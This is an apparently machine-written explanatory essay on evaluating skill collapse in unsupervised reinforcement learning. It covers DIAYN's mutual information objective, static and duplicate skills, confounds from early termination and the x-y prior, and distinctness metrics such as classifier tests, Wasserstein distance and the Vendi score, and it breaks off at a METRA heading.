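# Measuring whether learned skills have collapsed: distinctness, state coverage and transfer to tasks

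## What skills are, and what it means for them to collapse

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, mostly positions, joint angles and velocities) and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent picks actions using a policy, which maps states to actions and is usually a neural network. In the standard setting, a designer writes a reward function that scores each step by how much it contributes to a task. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

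Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains an agent without a task reward. Writing a good reward takes work, and each one covers a single task, so researchers want agents to first learn behaviours that help with many later tasks. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) split the process into two stages. During pretraining, the agent interacts with the environment without a task reward. Once given a task, it selects or combines the behaviours it has learned, or continues training from them.

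The policy has learned a set of skills. It takes a skill code z as an extra input alongside the state, and a skill is the behaviour it produces while z stays fixed. The code can be an entry in a finite list, such as the numbers 1 to 10, or a vector of real numbers. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) holds each code for a whole episode, meaning one run from start to reset. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to let people steer robots with five or six buttons, and holds each code for ten steps.

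Eysenbach and colleagues' method, called DIAYN after the paper's title, used no task reward. It produced a simulated "half cheetah" that ran forwards and backwards at various speeds and did flips, and a one-legged hopper that hopped in both directions and dived.

### The mutual information objective

With no task reward, something else has to drive the training. The usual choice is the mutual information between visited states and skill codes, I(S;Z), which measures how much a state reveals about the code that was active. There are two ways to write it:

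I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Written as H(Z) − H(Z|S), the score is high when the codes vary a lot and the code can be identified from the state. Written as H(S) − H(S|Z), it is high when the agent visits many different states overall but only a narrow range under any one code. The two expressions are always equal, but they lead to different algorithms because different parts of them are easy to estimate.

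DIAYN starts from H(Z) − H(Z|S). The designer chooses the distribution of codes p(z), so H(Z) is known. H(Z|S) is harder, since it depends on the true probability of each code given a state, p(z|s), and computing that would mean summing over all states and skills. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to guess the code from a visited state. Putting the guess in place of the true probability gives a lower bound:

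I(S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

The bound holds because no guess can, on average, give the actual codes a higher log-probability than the true p(z|s) does. The better the discriminator, the smaller the gap. At each step the agent then receives the reward

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With ten equally likely codes, the reward is zero if the discriminator gives every code a probability of 0.1. If it gives the right code 0.9, the reward is about 2.20 (in natural-log units), and at complete certainty the reward reaches its maximum of log 10, about 2.30. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that objectives of this type can saturate once the classifier separates the skills perfectly. Training alternates between the two networks. It draws a code, runs the policy with it, rewards the policy for reaching recognisable states, and updates the discriminator on the states the policy visited. Both networks' objectives improve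 when the codes are easier to recognise from the states, so training is cooperative and DIAYN avoids much of the instability of adversarial training.

Eysenbach and colleagues recognised from the start that distinguishable skills need not be diverse in any interesting sense, because a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart. They therefore added a term, H(A|S,Z), that rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. A skill with noisy actions stays recognisable only if its states lie well away from those of the other skills, so the noise should push the skills apart. The evidence below casts doubt on whether it pushes them far enough.

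DIAYN is closely related to several other methods. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) had already maximized the mutual information between the code and the final state of a run. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS; Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) applies the other decomposition to single transitions, H(s'|s) − H(s'|s,z), using a learned model that predicts the next state s' under each skill. Outside robotics, *UpSkill* (2026) trains language models on a mutual information objective to get more varied responses.

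### Potential and effective empowerment

The objective descends from an older idea. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, asked how much information an agent could send to its own sensors through its actions. Suppose the agent is about to take n actions in a row. Write A for the whole sequence and S for what its sensors read n steps later. Empowerment is then

max over p(a) of I(A;S)

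where the maximum runs over every possible way of choosing the action sequence. Information theorists call this the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from the actuators through the world to the sensors. Empowerment is zero when the actions make no difference that the agent can sense. In a deterministic world with eight reachable, distinguishable outcomes it is three bits.

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a universal, task-free utility, reasoning that a bacterium in sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money all have more options open to them. They also illustrated that control need not be useful, with a hypothetical animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. Similarly, a robot that strikes recognisable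 poses on the ground has control that may not be useful.

Empowerment in this original sense belongs to a situation, and what the agent actually does there is irrelevant. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the measurement to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains. DIAYN and its relatives, by contrast, score the behaviour of one particular policy. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, keep the two quantities apart, and credit the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy:

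- Effective empowerment is the mutual information between skill codes and future states that a particular skill-conditioned policy achieves from a given starting state.
- Potential empowerment is the largest value that any skill-conditioned policy could achieve from that starting state.

In their example, a hiker increases potential empowerment by climbing to a summit where many trails begin. Effective empowerment is walking down a different trail for each code.

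Skill-discovery methods maximize effective empowerment, though their papers tend to call it just "empowerment". Eysenbach and colleagues interpret I(S;Z) as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills, Gregor and colleagues treat their average reward as an estimate of the empowerment in a state, and *COLLIE* (2026) still lists I(s,z) as a typical empowerment measure. A high score is good evidence that the codes steer the agent in ways a discriminator can detect, but weak evidence about how much the agent could have done from the same state, because with ten codes the score cannot exceed log 10 even where the agent could reach thousands of states. Ji and colleagues also prove results about when empowerment helps an agent adapt to new tasks, but those results concern potential empowerment.

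### Static, duplicate and inconsistent skills

A skill set has collapsed when it contains little usable variety. This can happen in three ways, and each affects I(S;Z) differently.

**Static skills** are easy to tell apart but barely move the agent: the robot stays where it is and raises a different leg for each code. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found this when they trained DIAYN with continuous codes on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. It learned to take up various postures in place and did not learn to walk. The formula explains why. With continuous codes and a Gaussian discriminator, the bound on mutual information is, up to a constant,

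−½ E‖z − μ(s)‖²

where μ(s) is the discriminator's best guess of the code. Distance travelled appears nowhere in it. If every code has its own setting of the joints, μ can read the code off the joint angles, and the score is as high as it would be for a robot that ran off in a different direction each time. Rescaling the states, or transforming them in any invertible way, leaves mutual information unchanged. The objective therefore has infinitely many optima, and Park and colleagues argue that training settles on whichever is easiest to reach. Bending a leg is easier than learning to walk.

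*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) compares two sets of four equally likely skills in a toy case. Each skill in the first set occupies a single state, while the second set explores more of the state space, yet both sets have the same mutual information.

Eysenbach and colleagues had reported better results for Ant, which learned to jump and to walk along curved paths. They used a finite list of codes, while Park and colleagues used continuous ones, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they do show how much can depend on the setup.

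**Duplicate skills** are different codes with the same behaviour, as when codes 2 and 3 both walk the robot into the same corner. Gregor and colleagues describe an agent with three options, one of which always leads to state s1 while the other two always lead to s2, so it effectively has two options. Duplicates do lower the objective. Three equally likely codes could carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but here the final state provides only about 0.92 bits of information about the code. If the choice of codes is fixed and uniform, a set full of duplicates scores below the maximum, which suggests, if anything, that the objective was not optimized well enough.

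**Inconsistent skills** are codes that each produce several unrelated behaviours. For example, under the same code the robot runs left on one attempt and rolls over on the next. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, attribute this to code spaces that are too small, because an agent with more behaviours than codes must use some codes for several behaviours. Mutual information need not fall. If no other code leads to running left or rolling over, the states in both behaviours still identify their code perfectly. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that on a simple grid the optimum of DIAYN's full objective divides the states evenly among the skills, with each skill spread uniformly over its share. With four codes and a large grid, each perfectly trained skill therefore spreads over a quarter of the grid.

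Some variation in what a code does is harmless, or even welcome. In Rho and colleagues' boxing game, a humanoid punches much harder under a given code if it has first leaned backwards than if it starts from a normal stance. The code's effect depends on the state, but predictably, so a player can learn the combination. Variation becomes a problem when whoever picks the code cannot predict the result.

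Papers use "collapse" and "degenerate" loosely for all of these failures. Laskin and colleagues call skills degenerate when one code maps to several behaviours. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), "skill collapse" means that all skills converge to similar behaviours, which is duplication. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) uses the phrase "redundant or locally confined skills", which covers both duplicate and static skills. Collapse can also mean that the system stops selecting most of its codes. Eysenbach and colleagues observed this in VIC, which learns p(z) during training. Codes that already did well were sampled more often, and the rest got no training. DIAYN keeps p(z) uniform for that reason. A report that skills "collapsed" could therefore mean almost opposite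 things about how distinct they were.

### Where static skills come from

Researchers disagree about whether to blame the objective or the way algorithms pursue it. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) showed that existing methods cover the state space poorly, but kept the mutual information objective. Its algorithm first explores widely, then assigns codes to the states it has found, which improves coverage. Laskin and colleagues also defend the objective and fault the estimators. They argue that maximizing H(Z) guarantees only varied codes, and that it would also force varied states if the code space were large enough, but DIAYN used 16-dimensional codes and DADS used codes with two to five dimensions.

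METRA draws the other conclusion. Mutual information compares probability distributions without accounting for distance between states, so METRA replaces it with a measure that grows with temporal distance, the smallest number of environment steps needed to get from one state to another.

Rho and colleagues describe mutual information as a way to decide which code goes with which behaviour. They hold that the behaviours themselves must come from another source, such as exploration, demonstrations or, in their own case, competitive games. This view fits much of the evidence on both sides. It fits the success of Campos and colleagues well, because a separate exploration phase supplied the variety and mutual information only labelled it. On this view, we should expect a static skill set when the labelling works but nothing supplies the variety.

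### When collapse would count as overoptimization

Overoptimization means that a learned reward keeps rising while performance by the true standard improves at first and then often gets worse. A high score on a useless skill set is therefore not enough to call it overoptimized. The term's meaning comes largely from work on language models trained against a learned reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the term the same way. The pattern is not limited to language models, since Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found such turning points across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

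Overoptimization means that further optimization raises the trained score while the outcome it was meant to track gets worse. For skills, the trained score is the discriminator's bound on I(S;Z), and the outcome is a repertoire that reaches many parts of the environment and helps with tasks. If a robot only ever posed on the ground, its objective was a poor proxy for usefulness from the first step. That is a defect, but it isn't overoptimization, because the robot's skills were never useful and so did not become less useful as its score rose.

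An imperfect score does not guarantee a decline either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks all outputs correctly, so using it to pick the best from a growing number of outputs cannot make the expected true reward fall steadily. Performance under an imperfect proxy can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or dip and recover.

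The discriminator cannot settle which of these has happened, because its guesses are what make up the score. That leaves the question of which measurements, made from outside the objective, would show that a skill set has been overoptimized. The candidates, in the order in which an evaluator would apply them:

1. Fair test conditions, so that the environment itself does not hide a collapse.
2. Distinctness: whether different codes produce different behaviour, and the same code the same behaviour.
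3. State coverage: how many regions the current policy reaches over a sample of skills (policy coverage), and how many the agent reached at any time in training (total coverage).
4. Zero-shot use: reaching given goals, or doing tasks, by choosing codes with no further training.
5. Finetuning: continuing to train the pretrained networks on a task reward, for which URLB is the standard benchmark.

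## Setting test conditions that do not hide a collapse

Before measuring a skill set, an evaluator has to work out how much of its usefulness came from the objective and how much from the environment. The mutual information objective does not favour walking over lying down in a recognisable pose. But the same objective can produce skills that move if the episode ends whenever the robot lies down, or if the discriminator's input leaves out the robot's posture. Measurements made under those conditions could fail to reveal that the skills would collapse without them.

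### How ending an episode early acts as a reward

Much of the early work on skills used OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning environments. In some of its robot tasks, including the one-legged Hopper, the episode ends as soon as the robot falls. The DeepMind Control Suite is a similar collection, but its episodes run for a fixed length, typically 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls.

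Ending an episode when the agent falls encourages balance, even though DIAYN's reward has no term for it. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over an episode, and DIAYN's reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), is zero when the discriminator guesses at chance and positive when it does better. A fall therefore forfeits the reward from all the steps that would have followed. Suppose there are 50 equally likely skills, so the reward can reach log 50 ≈ 3.91 per step. A skill that falls after 50 steps gets a total of at most about 196, even if the discriminator recognizes it perfectly. A hopper that stands for 1,000 steps gets about 1,610 (without discounting), even if the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of only 0.1.

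Eysenbach and colleagues intended this effect. The term −log p(z) is a constant that does not depend on the policy, and they keep it partly because it encourages the agent to stay alive. Without it the reward would never be positive, and the best strategy would be to end the episode as soon as possible. They say a designer can drop the term in tasks such as mountain car, where the agent should finish quickly. Whether to keep the term therefore depends on whether the task favours long or short episodes.

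In *CIC*, Laskin and colleagues tested how much this helps. They trained three agents on the Gym and DeepMind Control versions of Hopper, without giving any of them the task reward:

- DIAYN.
- ICM, a curiosity method that rewards the agent for reaching states its own model predicts badly.
- A constant-reward agent, which received 1.0 for every step whatever it did.

They then scored the resulting behaviour with each environment's task reward.

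| Agent | Gym Hopper (ends on a fall) | DeepMind Control Hopper (always 1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | Highest score, by standing and balancing | Near zero |
| DIAYN | Between the other two | Near zero |
| ICM | Lowest score | Above zero |

The constant-reward agent beat DIAYN in Gym, even though its reward contained no information about skills. A good Gym score is therefore poor evidence that DIAYN's objective produced useful behaviour.

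The test's scoring also rewarded the agents for staying up, which early termination had already taught them to do. According to the Gym documentation, Hopper's task reward is the sum of an "alive bonus", a reward for moving forwards and a small penalty for large actions. With a bonus of 1 per step, standing still for a full episode earns about 1,000, roughly the highest score any of the three agents reached.

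Laskin and colleagues conclude that ICM learned diverse behaviours in both the Gym and DeepMind Control versions, but its best score in the DeepMind Control version was only about 3 out of a possible 1,000, which is too low to count as hopping. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against DIAYN's Gym results than for ICM.

Comparing the two Hoppers also doesn't isolate the effect of early termination, since they have different reward functions and simulated bodies. A cleaner experiment would change only the termination rule. This is easy in Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, a Hopper episode ends only at the 1,000-step limit when `terminate_when_unhealthy` is false.

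Early termination cannot explain all of DIAYN's early success either. Episodes in Gym's half cheetah environment do not end when the cheetah falls, yet DIAYN learned running and flipping skills there.

### Why the easiest skills might be ways of lying down

Shortly before *CIC*, *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats et al., 2021) offered an explanation for the poor results of skill-discovery methods in DeepMind Control. An accurate discriminator is easier to train with fewer codes, so designers keep the code space small. The version of DIAYN in *URLB* had 16 separate codes. In Gym, early termination removes most behaviours that involve falling, so a few codes are enough to label the rest. The fixed-length episodes in DeepMind Control allow many more behaviours, and the skills most likely to be classified correctly are different ways of lying on the ground.

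*URLB* offers the hypothesis that small code spaces cause static skills, but does not test it. Later pictures in *CIC* are consistent with this hypothesis. They show DIAYN's skills holding a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot in fixed poses, which earlier researchers had compared to yoga. The pictures confirm that static skills appear, but not that small code spaces cause them.

Laskin and colleagues also expected more powerful discriminators to improve exploration, but a result in *CIC* suggests that a better discriminator is not enough if nothing else pushes the agent towards varied behaviour. CIC has a stronger discriminator, built to handle 64-dimensional codes, and normally rewards the agent separately for visiting varied states. When Laskin and colleagues removed the reward for variety and used the discriminator's score as the reward instead, the policy collapsed. The test was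 small, with three training runs on one task (getting a four-legged robot to stand).

### Limiting what the discriminator can see

A designer can also prevent static skills by hiding posture from the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a way to add prior knowledge. They replace q(z|s) with q(z|f(s)), where f(s) is a chosen part of the state, such as the position of the robot's centre of mass. The discriminator then cannot distinguish two poses at the same spot, so skills must go to different places for it to recognise their codes. Sharma and colleagues use the robot's horizontal coordinates and call this the "x-y prior".

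The prior changes the objective from I(S;Z) to I(f(S);Z). Discarding part of the state can never add information about the code, so

I(f(S);Z) ≤ I(S;Z)

If a robot's position carries a lot of information about the code, so does its full state. The reverse does not hold for a robot that only poses, because its full state identifies the code while its position carries almost no information about it.

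Eysenbach and colleagues used the prior in a single experiment, where a second policy chose among Ant's skills to steer it through a series of waypoints. The prior improved the result, and they reported that version separately. It later became part of the standard comparison. Sharma and colleagues write that DIAYN needed the prior to produce competitive navigation skills, and they used it for both DIAYN and DADS in their quantitative tests on Ant. These tests compare the two methods fairly, but they cannot show that either objective would discover walking without the prior.

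Whether DADS needs the prior is less clear. Sharma and colleagues also trained it on Ant without the prior, and reported that adding the prior made each skill's path more repeatable. In Park and colleagues' 2022 experiments, DADS with continuous codes and no prior learned only poses on Ant, as DIAYN did. They also object to the prior because someone has to pick the important dimensions by hand, and the agent then neglects any behaviour that does not involve moving around. If the test counts how many x-y regions the skills reach, an agent with the x-y prior has trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures.

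Park and colleagues trained METRA without the x-y prior or early termination, but they gave the agent a milder form of help in the image-based Quadruped and Humanoid tasks, where it sees only camera images. They coloured the floor with a gradient so that the agent could infer its location. On a plain floor, images from a camera that follows the robot can look the same in two different places, and no method that relies on those images could tell the places apart.

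The coloured floor makes position visible without hiding posture, so an agent can still score well on mutual information by holding different poses. DIAYN and CIC trained with the same floors and did not learn to move around, which supports this. METRA's advantage over them therefore can't come from the floor alone. It may still depend on the floor, and a run on a plain floor would show whether it does.

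### Choosing how to run the test

Episodes should have a fixed length during both pretraining and testing. If an evaluator turns off early termination only for the test, the agent will already have learned to balance from it during pretraining. Early termination is easy to leave on by accident, because the Farama Foundation lists termination on a fall as the default for Hopper. There can be good reasons to keep it, such as when a real robot would have to stop after a fall, but the evaluator should then report it as a form of supervision.

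Episode length also affects the result, because a walking skill gets further in a longer episode and a pose does not. METRA's episodes lasted 200 steps for Ant and 400 for Quadruped and Humanoid. Sharma and colleagues also used 200 for Ant, but used 1,000 for Humanoid because longer episodes helped filter out unstable gaits. All methods in a comparison need the same episode length.

An evaluator can run every code in a finite list but has to sample continuous codes. METRA's evaluation used 48 random codes. If a behaviour occupies a fraction f of the code space, n random draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a behaviour that fills 5% of the space, 48 draws miss it about 9% of the time and 10 draws about 60% of the time. Larger samples also tend to reach more regions, so coverage counts are comparable only when every method gets the same number of draws.

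The evaluator should draw skills at random and show every one drawn. Laskin and colleagues write that most of CIC's skills were rather chaotic, although fixing particular skill codes produced structured behaviours such as walking and flipping. A gallery of chosen skills would therefore make CIC look much better than a random sample would.

The evaluator also has to choose between deterministic and randomly sampled actions. With deterministic actions, which METRA's coverage test used, differences between runs come mostly from the code, whereas random actions can scatter a robot across extra regions that no code reliably reaches. But one deterministic run per code cannot reveal inconsistent skills. Repeating the run may not help much either in an environment like Gym's Hopper, where noise changes each starting state variable by at most 0.005.

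A reasonable compromise is to measure coverage with deterministic runs and consistency with several runs that use random actions. Sharma and colleagues ran each Ant skill repeatedly and measured how far the ant's positions spread. DIAYN's skills varied much more than those from DADS, even with the x-y prior, which a single run per skill would not have shown.

Finally, the evaluator needs several seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so each new seed requires training the agent again from the beginning. Eysenbach and colleagues typically used five seeds, METRA's main comparisons used eight, and the main results in *URLB* and *CIC* used ten per task. Sampling more skills does not replace training with more seeds, because 48 skills from each of eight runs give 384 trajectories but only eight independent tests of whether the method collapses.

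Averages can hide a collapse that affects only some seeds. *CIC* reports the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This makes comparisons less sensitive to outliers, but if two of eight runs collapsed, the interquartile mean would exclude both. Plotting every seed separately avoids the problem, and the METRA paper does this for its learned trajectories.

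### Two control agents

The first control is an untrained policy: the same network with its initial random weights, run with the same codes, episode length and type of actions. It rules out the possibility that the apparent variety was there before training. A random network can already respond a little differently to different codes, and random actions can move a robot some distance. Pretraining deserves credit only for what goes beyond this. (URLB's random-initialization baseline is different, because it goes on to train on the task reward.)

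Eysenbach and colleagues made this comparison using the benchmark task rewards. On half cheetah, untrained skills scored near zero and trained skills rarely did, which is good evidence that training had changed the behaviour. On Ant, untrained skills that did nothing scored close to 1,000 because the benchmark adds a survival bonus. The trained skills scored lower, although they made the ant run in different patterns. Without the control, a reader could mistake a score of several hundred on Ant for success, when standing still would have scored higher.

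The second control is the constant-reward agent from the Hopper experiment. It is trained like the skill agent but receives a reward of 1.0 at every step. If it matches the skill agent's task score, early termination or a survival bonus is enough to explain that score. It is also a check on the set-up. When every episode has the same length, all behaviours earn the same total reward, so this agent has nothing to learn. If it still learns to balance, some episodes are probably ending early.

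Neither control can reveal the effect of the x-y prior, because neither agent learns from a discriminator. To measure how much the prior contributed, the evaluator has to retrain the skill agent with a discriminator that takes the full state as input.

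## Measuring how distinct the skills are

Once the test conditions are settled, an evaluator can check whether the skill code changes what the agent does, usually by measuring how well a classifier can predict the code from the agent's states. This test is easy to run and finds duplicate skills, but it doesn't measure how far apart the skills are. That requires a distance measure, and researchers disagree about whether the training objective needs one too.

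### Testing with a fresh classifier

The discriminator already guesses codes from states, so it is tempting to report its accuracy at the end of training. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, note that a discriminator usually learns from a replay buffer, a store of experience from many earlier versions of the policy. It may therefore fit the final version badly. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, adds that a discriminator can easily overfit to the near-random skills at the start of training. An evaluator can avoid both problems by training a new classifier on the finished policy:

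1. Freeze the policy and run every code several times (say 20), with randomly sampled actions.
2. Set aside a quarter of the runs for testing. Split by whole runs, because neighbouring states within a run are almost identical and would leak the answer.
3. Train a new classifier q(z|s) on the remaining runs.
4. On the held-out runs, compute the accuracy and the information estimate Î = H(Z) + the average of log₂ q(z|s).

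Î is the lower bound that DIAYN trains on, expressed in bits. With 16 equally likely skills, random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25% and an Î of zero. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) converts the discriminator's average reward into an effective number of skills, which here is 2 to the power Î. An Î of 3 bits therefore corresponds to 8 perfectly distinguishable skills.

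Both numbers are worth reporting because Î drops sharply when the classifier is overconfident. Suppose the classifier is right and certain on 95% of states, but gives the true code a probability of one in a million on the rest. Its accuracy is 95%, but Î is about 3 bits out of a possible 4. A gap like this suggests that the classifier is badly calibrated, and the skills may be fine.

The score also depends on how much of a run the classifier sees. All skills start from nearly the same state, so no classifier could identify the code from the first step. To label a whole run, an evaluator can multiply the discriminator's probabilities for each code over all the states and pick the code with the largest product. Eysenbach and colleagues used this rule to find the skill closest to an expert's demonstration. It works for measuring accuracy, but it treats neighbouring states as independent evidence,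 so the products are too confident to use in Î.

The same test should also be run on the untrained control policy. If its actions are deterministic, repeated runs with the same code barely differ, and a classifier might tell the policy's codes apart almost perfectly from differences too small to see.

### Why the score cannot show how far apart the skills are

The information score has a ceiling. For N skills,

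I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log N

The first inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty about a code from a finite list cannot be negative. The second holds because a choice among N options is most uncertain when all are equally likely. With equally likely skills, the score reaches log N if and only if the code can be determined from every state. The score has no such ceiling for continuous codes, but an evaluator can impose one by drawing N codes and having the classifier choose among them.

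Two skill sets might each contain 16 equally likely skills that end at evenly spaced points along a line, with a classifier predicting the skill from the final state. The points are 0.01 metres apart in the first set, which spans 15 centimetres, and 10 metres apart in the second, which spans 150 metres. If each skill reliably ends at its own point, the final state identifies the skill in both sets. Both sets therefore get 100% accuracy and log₂ 16 = 4 bits of mutual information, the maximum for 16 skills, even though the second spans a thousand times the distance.

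*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot signals its code by lifting its hand 9 or 10 centimetres. The paper also shows a trained policy whose skills all seem to turn clockwise, even though the training objective included mutual information.

The problem extends beyond physical distance. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a case with two equally likely skills, where useful exploration means taking the action "read". One skill reads with probability 2s and otherwise takes the action "label 0", while the other always takes "label 1". The two skills are perfectly distinguishable for any s from 0 to ½, so an agent that never reads gets the same maximal score as one that reads half the time.

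For DIAYN and its relatives, this test is nearly the training objective recomputed with a new classifier, so the score shows whether training worked as intended. If 16 codes form eight pairs of duplicates, each state is consistent with two codes, so accuracy falls to 50% and the information to 3 bits.

Inconsistent skills can lower the score exactly as much as duplicate skills. Suppose each code produces its own behaviour half the time and the next code's behaviour the other half. Each behaviour then has two possible codes, so the result is again 50% and 3 bits. An evaluator can tell the two failures apart by tabulating which codes the classifier confuses. It confuses duplicates only within their pair, but it confuses each inconsistent code with the codes on either side.

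The test still misses inconsistent skills whose behaviours no other code produces, and static skills can get full marks.

A score below the ceiling can also mean that the designer asked for too many skills. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) shows that when skills outnumber distinguishable states, removing a skill can increase the mutual information. Gregor and colleagues' agent had three options that led to only two outcomes, and dropping a duplicate would have raised its mutual information from 0.92 bits to 1 bit. An evaluator comparing skill sets of different sizes should therefore report mutual information both in bits and as a percentage of the ceiling.

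### Adding distance to the measurement

The simplest addition is to measure how far each skill moves the agent. Park and colleagues (2022) averaged ‖s_T − s₀‖, the distance between the last and first states of a run, after rescaling each state dimension. In HalfCheetah and Ant, agents trained with DIAYN and DADS moved less than a random policy. Park and colleagues explain that still, predictable behaviour makes the skill's code easier to recover. The low displacement is strong evidence that the skills are static, which the classifier test could not have shown. But displacement can mislead, because a robot that runs in a circle may end up where it began.

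An evaluator can compare two skills using the Wasserstein distance between the states they visit. The evaluator takes n states from each skill and pairs each state from one skill with a state from the other, so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the Wasserstein distance. In the 16-skill example, the distance between the final states of neighbouring skills is 0.01 metres in one set and 10 metres in the other.

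Other common ways to compare distributions lack this property. *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (2018) considers three policies that each always follow a different path. Every pair is equally different by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or total variation distance, however close the paths are.

There are several useful comparisons to make:

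- **With the starting states.** *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) trains skills to increase this distance. As a measurement, it would expose skills that stay put.
- **With the nearest other skill.** The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by He and colleagues that pushes each policy away from its closest neighbour. The smallest distance reveals duplicates that a large average could hide.
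- **With more runs of the same code.** If these differ from each other as much as they differ from other skills' runs, the code is inconsistent. This comparison can find the inconsistency that the classifier misses.

These measures depend on which features go into the distance. Ant has eight joints, so if two poses differ by half a radian at every joint, their joint angles are √(8 × 0.25) ≈ 1.41 apart. Without rescaling, that equals the distance between two identical poses 1.41 metres apart. A set of static skills can therefore look fairly diverse unless the evaluator removes the joint angles or gives them less weight.

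The evaluator can also keep the classifier but give it only chosen coordinates, as the x-y prior does for the discriminator. According to *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022), how well skills can be told apart depends crucially on the observations used to define them. For example, a classifier that receives only position can't distinguish a flip from a crouch at the same spot.

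Even with chosen coordinates, the measure does not reflect how far apart the skills are, since a pose that shifts the body by a centimetre can be enough to identify the skill. Adding noise can fix this. *Latent Skill Planning* adds noise to the classifier's input during training so that skills have to differ more, and an evaluator can do the same during testing. If the evaluator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres to the endpoints in the 16-skill example, the set with 0.01-metre gaps can carry at most about 0.14 bits, while the set with 10-metre gaps keeps essentially all 4 bits. The evaluator has to choose the amount of noise based on how large a difference should count.

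Rho and colleagues use features closer to human judgement. They film each skill for five seconds, have a vision-language model describe the clip in a sentence, and convert the sentences into vectors. The diversity score is the average cosine distance between the vectors, and any pair containing a clip with "no semantic meaning" is given a distance of zero.

On Ant and a humanoid, their game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the strongest of DIAYN, DADS and METRA. However, the prompt affects which skills count as meaningful. For a robot arm, the prompt covers only which part of the table the arm moves over, so a skill that keeps the arm over one corner can count. This is reasonable in their air hockey game, because the arm hits the puck by switching quickly between nearly static skills. The method films only one run per skill, so it cannot detect skills whose behavior varies between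 runs.

### The Vendi score

Pairwise distances leave the evaluator with a table of numbers. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), reduces such a table to an effective number of different items, and Lintunen applies it to skills. The evaluator chooses a similarity function k that equals 1 for identical skills, and fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair. Writing λ₁, …, λₙ for the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

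VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to 1, so we can calculate their entropy as we would for probabilities. The score is 1 if all skills are identical and n if they have no similarity. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation needed to find the eigenvalues grows with n³, which is negligible for 48 sampled skills.

Two skills are enough to show how it works. If their similarity is k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. One of Lintunen's similarity functions is exp(−distance), where the distance is between the skills' average states. It gives these results:

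| Distance between the two skills | Unit used | Similarity | Vendi score | Information about the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | metres | 0.990 | 1.03 | 1 bit |
| 0.01 m | centimetres | 0.368 | 1.87 | 1 bit |
| 10 m | metres | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 1 bit |

The Vendi score separates the static pair from the mobile pair when the features are measured in metres, which mutual information cannot do. But switching to centimetres makes the static pair look almost fully diverse. A Vendi score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the similarity function, the features and their units.

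Lintunen's own demonstration used a different similarity function, the overlap between the regions that two skills visit. The method draws a sphere around each observation that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour from the same skill, then counts how many of the other skill's observations fall inside. In a two-dimensional environment, eight random skills scored 2.646, and eight skills trained with mutual information scored 7.617.

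The spheres shrink when a skill's observations lie close together. Tightly held poses only a centimetre apart would therefore barely overlap, and could score close to the maximum. The rise from 2.646 to 7.617 is good evidence that training removed overlap, but weak evidence that the skills are far apart.

Two other functions in *VendiRL* measure different kinds of variety. One is the cosine similarity between average states, which compares directions from the origin and so treats a short walk and a long walk in the same direction as identical. The other compares how widely the skills spread, whatever their direction.

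Lintunen presents the user's freedom to decide what diversity means as the main advantage. The method also uses the Vendi score as a training reward, so the score is no longer an independent check. Lintunen has not tested whether skills with high scores help on later tasks.

### How METRA builds distance into the objective

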